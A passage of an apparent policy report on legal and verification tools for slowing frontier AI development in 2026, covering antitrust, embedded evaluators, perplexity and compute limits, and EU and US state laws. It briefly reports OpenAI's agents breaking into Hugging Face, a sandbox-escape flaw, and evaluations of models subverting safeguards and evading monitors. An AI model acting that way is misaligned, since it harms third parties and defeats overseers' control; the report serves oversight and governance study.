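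The developers would therefore have to argue that safety helps competition. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. This argument is persuasive if the catastrophe is reasonably likely and would shut down the market. The evidence of 2026 supports concern, but a court would have trouble estimating the probability of such a catastrophe, as researchers do. A plaintiff could also propose a less restrictive rule, such as requiring each developer to meet a safety standard before it trains, so that only those that fall short have to wait.

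Sharing test results has a clearer benefit, since a company could learn of a danger before its own model causes harm. But results from an unreleased model also show rivals how capable it is and perhaps when it will launch, which could help them slow down together without an explicit agreement. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) describes a case involving this kind of risk. Agri Stats, a data company, collected figures on prices, output and costs from meat processors, sometimes weekly, and sent them back to the industry in loosely anonymised reports. The Justice Department and six states took the unusual step of suing over the exchange itself, and reached a proposed settlement in May 2026. AI developers could lower the risk by sharing faults and their fixes through an independent body and leaving out launch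 dates and training plans.

The *ancillary restraints* doctrine permits some otherwise unlawful limits if they support a legitimate joint project. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* describes a strict version of the test, which the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia have urged the federal agencies to adopt. Under this version, a limit must be subordinate to the project and reasonably necessary to achieve its purpose, and making the project easier is not enough. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives joint research as an example of a project that may need terms competitors could not otherwise lawfully agree on.

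An agreement to share test results could include such limits. Developers might promise to keep a rival's security flaw secret, or not to train their models on shared test questions, since doing so would make later results meaningless. They might even stop runs exposed to a common flaw while they fixed it together. The three-month limit on its own supports no larger project. If the developers attached it to a research consortium, they would have to explain why the research needed everyone to stop training, and why the stop had to last three months.

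John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the laboratories have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. According to Clubic, he says they could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow. Changing the wording would not help if the companies still agreed on a speed. But an agreement on a common protocol could differ in substance, because it would let a developer that met the protocol early go ahead, which a three-month limit would not.

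### What existing law already protects

Congress eased the rules for joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees qualifying joint ventures a rule-of-reason analysis, and participants that notify the authorities face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. A joint project to develop better alignment tests could qualify. However, the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development, unless the restriction is needed to protect proprietary information. A limit on how much each company may train its own models therefore appears to fall outside the Act's protection. Holland & Knight calls the protection "partial" for pacing agreements and recommends engaging with the government.

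A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department, which may reply with a business-review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, can issue advisory opinions. These letters and opinions can reassure companies about a well-defined plan, and a court may find them persuasive, but they do not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing.

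In 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their joint statement covered technical matters such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not commercially sensitive information about prices, output or strategic plans. Details of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or of a flaw that lets a model out of its sandbox, would be close to the technical information the statement covered. An analysis on Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, warns that the statement does not necessarily settle questions about sharing information on the pace of development, capabilities or release timing.

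Companies have less general guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and did not ask for comments on new ones until February 2026. The states that commented opposed special exceptions for particular industries.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least permit them by issuing what he called "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a larger request, in which AI companies approached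 Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

These requests would permit very different things. Companies can probably discuss a security flaw without a waiver, but an agreement to limit training would need legal protection for both the discussions and the limits themselves. An agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create a new statutory exemption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

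Current and former antitrust officials were mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned whether companies asking for both were sincere. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. He mentioned the 2014 cyber statement, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

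Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division before the current administration, said AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that they need no exemption for legitimate safety work, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

These answers help more with the agreement to share test results than with the three-month limit. A company that wants to exchange information about flaws can try to fit its plan within the existing rules. Kanter may be right that the law allows legitimate safety work, but he does not treat a joint slowdown as an ordinary example of it, so his view offers little help to a company that wants everyone to stop training.

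Most of the antitrust experts whose answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in November also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives and that the government should regulate them in advance. Another warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Only a few were open to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the contributors or say how many there were, so their answers are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is. Hanley and Rao (2026) were harsher in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request "a ruse".

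Even a company that expects to win in court may hesitate to test the law. Clubic notes that a federal investigation into such conduct has no strict deadline and can last for years. Companies might have to produce millions of pages, and investigators could take devices from several hundred employees. Ferguson has reportedly said that Trump would have the final word on AI policy, so companies cannot predict the government's response from legal doctrine alone.

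### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They filed in federal court in the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, but it traces the alleged coordination to the employees' letter in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

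The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that they do not object to requests for an antitrust exemption. They argue that rivals cannot "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the *Professional Engineers* decision.

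The plaintiffs' hardest task may be proving an agreement. Four leaders publicly endorsed the same idea on the same day, which is suggestive, but their endorsements did not set a common speed, a limit on computing power or a date for stopping. Altman promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, but that would not by itself reduce output. The employees' letter is also weak evidence of a private deal, because it asked the government to act, and American law generally protects joint appeals to government. The plaintiffs need evidence of an agreement rather than just similar behaviour. Private messages between the companies could provide it, if such messages exist and the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see them.

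Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models, and their summer pauses appear to have been separate decisions. Subscribers might still argue that they would have received better models sooner, but they would need a way to estimate what those models would have been worth.

When the press covered the case in September, the class was only proposed and no report described a ruling. The four companies had not responded by 19 September, so the claims remain allegations. They could still make companies more cautious, because private lawsuits can cost far more than an official penalty. In 2020, the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating on purchase prices. By mid-2026, sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages.

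### The European carmakers

The European Commission has also punished an agreement about technical progress. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about $1 billion over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had worked together on the technology, then agreed not to compete by making their cars cleaner than the law required. The case did not depend on any agreement about prices. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement.

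AI developers could point out that the carmakers held back a cleaner product, while a joint slowdown would hold back capabilities for the sake of safety. That difference matters, but the case is still a warning to developers writing common safety standards. A standard that sets a minimum lets each company do more. If the companies also agreed not to exceed it, they would be doing much the same as the carmakers did. Roger Alford, the former antitrust official, says that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose laboratories to accusations of manipulating quality, Clubic reports. The case also shows why an American waiver might not be enough, because companies that sell in Europe must also follow European competition law.

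### What a company may do alone, and what a mandate changes

A company that decides independently can delay a training run, withhold a model or admit outside evaluators without an antitrust problem under Section 1. On the public evidence, Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's September pause were both independent decisions. A company may also respond to what its rivals do. American law does not forbid competitors to act alike if each decides for itself, even when each expects the others to react.

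This leaves legal room for the kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which depends on firms reacting quickly to each other's progress. Exchanging training plans privately would speed up those reactions but could become evidence of an agreement. Publishing information is safer, especially when it is useful to customers and evaluators as well as rivals. But a public statement that a company will pause if a named competitor does the same could still look like an offer. Anthropic's promise to delay if all relevant competitors can show adequate safety is less direct, though it also makes Anthropic's conduct depend on theirs.

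A government mandate would remove most of the antitrust risk because the companies would not have to agree with one another. If Congress banned training above a set level for three months, each developer would stop because the law required it. The developers could lobby for such a law together. They would still face antitrust risk if they privately agreed to go beyond the law or, like the carmakers, to do no more than it required.

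Official encouragement offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the scheme legal. Government mediation, which Amodei's September essay mentions as an alternative to an antitrust waiver, might therefore not protect companies that agreed on limits themselves. Without some legal authority behind it, the White House Accord would not protect a joint limit on training either.

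By November, Amodei was describing his second step as democratic governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI". OpenAI's November proposal is much more exposed to antitrust law because it relies on a pact among competitors, which neither the law Amodei proposed nor Anthropic's own measures require.

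## How anyone could check that a developer has slowed down

An agreement or a law to slow development works only if someone can find out whether each company has complied. In 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on what the companies told them. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run or will see the run begin. The best independent support for the delay comes from securities law. Anthropic's October prospectus had already told investors that the company had recently put off a pretraining run for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The blogger therefore believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, although outsiders can't audit the dates.

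To confirm a slowdown, an outsider would need to know what the company had planned, when work stopped and restarted, how it used its staff and chips in between, and how quickly its models were improving before and after.

### Evaluators inside the company

Bank regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks to work alongside staff and look for risks before they reach the public. In his September essay, Amodei cited this as a precedent for embedded evaluators, whom he called "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they were to have desks, badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

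Anthropic admitted the first team on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

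METR is the only evaluator at the top of a three-tier system. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, groups at the bottom, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle receive more information and can publish without permission.

The exception for model architecture could make it harder to judge how fast a developer is moving. A better architecture can let a company train a stronger model with the same chips, so a team that doesn't know about it may underestimate how much better the next model will be.

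Bank examiners also represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice, and he expects the team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His objection is weaker when the question is narrow. One person who can see the schedule of jobs on a computing cluster could confirm that a pretraining run has not started, but confirming that hundreds of researchers have slowed down would take many more people.

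METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic, finding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report cited a small staff survey with overly coarse questions (METR, 2026). For a 2025 review, METR relied on internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A team working in a developer's office is more likely to learn about something it did not know to ask for.

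### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the four organisations in its pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which includes independent assessment.

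Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms on which four outside groups will work with OpenAI. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

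Several safety researchers say this falls far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

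OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He has his own dispute with the company, but the published terms support his criticism, since assessors must ask to speak to anyone not on the list, while an employee does not normally need clearance to speak to a colleague.

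Zvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For verifying a slowdown, that is a bigger problem than the missing Slack account. If OpenAI announced another pause, METR might notice that records from the largest run had stopped arriving, but nobody would be responsible for confirming the pause.

### Measuring a company's pace

METR's November study of Anthropic tried a different kind of check, in which an outsider measures speed directly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent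 confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports.

Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anyone who judges a slowdown only by released models could therefore be wrong.

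This method can probably detect only large changes. Stopping completely for six weeks would lower a rate of 1.9 to about 1.7, which is well within METR's margin of error. An evaluator using the index could notice if Anthropic halved its pace, but would have to confirm the current delay from schedules and computing records.

Readers of the study also had to take much of it on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold them from the public, but not from an inspector bound to secrecy. METR could still report its overall judgement, including that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration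 that was occurring".

### A wait before the next model

A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, keeps a new model from immediately helping to build the next one. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says the wait would prevent AI's self-improvement "from accelerating out of control". He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

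The table assumes that each model takes 12 weeks (84 days) to build, that work on it starts only once the previous one can help, and that nothing useful happens during the wait. A company with no waiting period completes about 4.3 cycles a year. If it waits *w* days after each model, every cycle takes 84 + *w* days, and the number of cycles per year falls by a fraction *w*/(84 + *w*). The last column repeats the calculation for a six-week cycle.

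| Wait after each model | Cycles a year at 12 weeks each | Reduction | Reduction at 6 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | – | – |
| 14 days | 3.7 | 14% | 25% |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 42% | 59% |
| 90 days | 2.1 | 52% | 68% |

For each cycle length, these reductions are upper bounds, because a real company would keep working during the wait. Its researchers could still use the previous model and would lose only the extra help the new one provides. They could prepare data, run small experiments, or begin a training run they had already designed. If they got half as much done during the wait as they normally would, the reductions for a 12-week cycle would be about 8, 26 and 35 percent. The effect would be smaller still if only some models counted as advancing the frontier.

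The twelve-week interval is an assumption, and the actual interval may be shorter. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Those dates do not show how long a cycle lasts, because training runs can overlap and several models can share the same pretraining.

A fixed wait has a larger effect as cycles get shorter, which is the main argument for it. If each generation really had to wait for help from the one before, a 60-day rule would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day rule at most four, however quickly AI could do the research. Anthropic's present 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which leaves room for a great deal of acceleration.

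The rule is harder to check than a start date. TechTrenches objects that the company itself draws the line between exempt safety work and capabilities research. That line is often unclear, because a training task that stops a model from cheating can also make it better at the job. A company could also use a nearly finished checkpoint before the waiting period begins, unless the rule covered checkpoints too. An evaluator could check compliance more easily if Anthropic's systems let only approved safety teams use the new model and logged each use, because a written instruction to staff would leave much less evidence.

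### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A rule that stops developers at a particular level of capability needs a way to measure that level. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. For a text of *N* tokens, its perplexity is

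PPL = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens) ]

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Perfect prediction gives 1. The expression inside the brackets is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, gives the equivalent formula for a loss measured in bits, with 2 in place of the exponential function.

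OpenAI measures perplexity on parts of its internal code that it keeps out of training. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company came to prefer such data because models are often trained on public test questions or close copies of them, so a better score may reflect only memorization. Perplexity can also be measured throughout pretraining, so a limit could apply before a dangerous model was finished.

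The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. That range is about as far from 0.76 as GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor models better, for example by finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he also thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

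Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their statement of 30 November. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test text. Code is repetitive and easier to predict than a novel, and OpenAI's models may have learned from other code in the same house style. A rival's model could do worse on OpenAI's test without being less capable. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a 100-character passage a total probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰. The model that splits the passage into 20 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while the one that splits it into 40 has a perplexity of 2, although both predicted the passage equally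 well. Measuring bits per character instead gives both models the same score, 0.4.

As Pachocki acknowledges, a model that reasons at length before it answers can become much more capable without any fall in perplexity, and better arithmetic cannot solve this problem. Reinforcement learning encourages such reasoning, so it may push a model past a dangerous level of capability without changing its score. The lowest achievable perplexity is also unknown.

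A binding limit based on perplexity would give developers a reason to score worse on the test, whereas today they want to score better. They could leave text resembling the test out of their training data, or report the score of an earlier checkpoint. An outside body could make this harder by keeping its own secret test set and testing every company's models on it. Even then, perplexity would work better as a warning that a pretraining run needs closer examination than as the only test of whether a model is safe.

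### Counting operations and watching data centres

Some rules instead set a threshold for the computation used in a training run, such as 10²⁶ operations. The developer can calculate the total before the run starts. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. An inspector can estimate the same total from the number of chips and the length of the run without seeing the model, so the developer reveals fewer secrets than it would in a capability test.

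Computing power measures what goes into a model, however, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that computing thresholds may quickly become outdated. They add that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. They would regulate large developers as businesses, regardless of the size of their models. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed combining the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's proposed rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the computing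 threshold with one based on capabilities.

METR's study shows that a computing limit might miss a large acceleration in AI progress. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. They attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. An inspector who tracked only the growth in training compute would have seen nothing unusual in a year when progress nearly doubled.

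Monitoring data centres means tracking where the computing power is and what it is used for. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. An authority could keep a register of chip sales, compare it with deliveries, and use satellite images and power records to look for undeclared sites. Inspectors could then examine logs of large jobs. If the developer had saved checkpoints during training, inspectors could expose a false log by repeating a randomly chosen part of the run and checking whether it produced the next checkpoint.

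Electricity use alone won't show whether a company has paused training, because it can use the same chips to serve customers and its power consumption may barely change. Reinforcement learning is particularly easy to mistake for ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, as it would for a customer. Inspectors would need to see what the chips are running, and advocates of an international halt accept that such access could leak sensitive information. Monitoring would also have to cover smaller sites as algorithms improved. It would be much better for checking compliance with a ban on enormous training runs than with a promise to do research more slowly.

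### What builds up during a pause

Much other work on AI continues during a halt to large training runs. Chipmakers keep delivering chips, builders finish data centres, and researchers can still find better algorithms through small experiments, with help from existing models. The first large run after the halt could use all of these gains at once.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a temporary stop could cause a sudden jump. Suppose a developer's computing power normally triples in a year and its algorithms become twice as efficient. Its effective computing power, the product of the two, grows sixfold. If a one-year ban on larger runs left both trends unchanged, the first run afterwards could use six times as much effective computing power as the last one before the ban. The developer would return to its old path immediately, without having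 built and studied the models in between.

The pause would probably weaken both trends. Companies that could not train larger models might order fewer chips, and some algorithms show their value only in large runs. If computing power doubled during the year and efficiency rose by a factor of 1.4, effective computing power would grow about 2.8-fold. That growth takes about seven months on the old trend, so a one-year ban would leave the developer about five months behind where it would have been. The delay would help if researchers used the year to improve safety, but the first run after the ban would still be a large step.

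A commenter on the essay agrees that progress could jump if developers stopped and then removed every limit, but objects that nobody is proposing this. The objection is fair for plans that raise a limit in stages. In the example of sixfold growth, a rule could let each new run use at most twice the effective computing power of the last, and require evaluators to study each model before the next run began. The developer would then need three runs to use the full sixfold increase.

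The reply is less convincing for pauses that companies design and end themselves, as OpenAI did in September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have set a public limit on how large a step the first run after a pause can be. A six-week delay leaves little time for gains to build up, but after a pause of a year or more, evaluators would need to see the plans for the first new run before it started.

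## What laws already in force can stop

Congress has not limited frontier training, so a developer that ignored every request to slow down would break no federal law by starting its next training run. But the European Union and several American states do regulate frontier developers. How far each law could slow a developer down depends on which companies it covers, whether it applies to training and internal deployment or only to release, whether an authority can order a halt, and how large the penalties are.

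### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

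The Commission can now demand documents from a company and evaluate its model, directly or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these steps "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days of revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled a frontier model in the four months since it gained these powers.

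The Act is weaker before release because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this exemption by counting a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pretraining run, so a company that plans to sell the model in Europe should assess its risks from then on. The Act would probably not apply at all to a model that a company used only for its own research, outside Europe.

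A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which makes the promise harder to ignore than an ordinary pledge. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does in its safety framework.

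### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

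Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

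SB 53 does not let any official block a model, but it can make a company's own promise to stop enforceable. If a company's published framework requires a halt and the company carries on, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to leave such promises out of their published frameworks. That is why it matters if, as Nathan Calvin complains, Anthropic's legal framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. A company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

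The $1 million penalty is small for the largest developers. Anthropic brought in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A leading company would lose far more than that by delaying a model, and in the two-developer game, a fine well below the gain from continuing doesn't change what either developer does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law closer to SB 53.

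| Law | Whom it covers | Training and internal deployment | Power to halt | Maximum penalty | Duties not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment for models intended for the EU market; probably not models kept in-house | Yes, but only over availability in the EU | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
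| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Yes, through a published framework and confidential summaries | None | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with thresholds close to California's | Mainly through a published framework | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | All main duties, until 1 January 2027 |

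*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The state added audit laws in September 2026, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. An audit can show that a company has broken its own rules, but it can stop a training run only if the law forbids the company from continuing after a failed audit.

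### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
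- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator who checks them from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The Accord covers training, which most of the EU's duties do not. But Trump called it only "morally binding", and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that nobody can enforce it because it creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't specify what auditors must test. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, while Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

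Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break these public promises. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a company that advertised independent audits it never commissioned might be breaking that law. But the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Such enforcement would discourage false claims about audits more than fast development, since the Accord contains no promise about speed.

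### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The FTC could bring the kind of case Londono describes, but the Force itself coordinates and advises.

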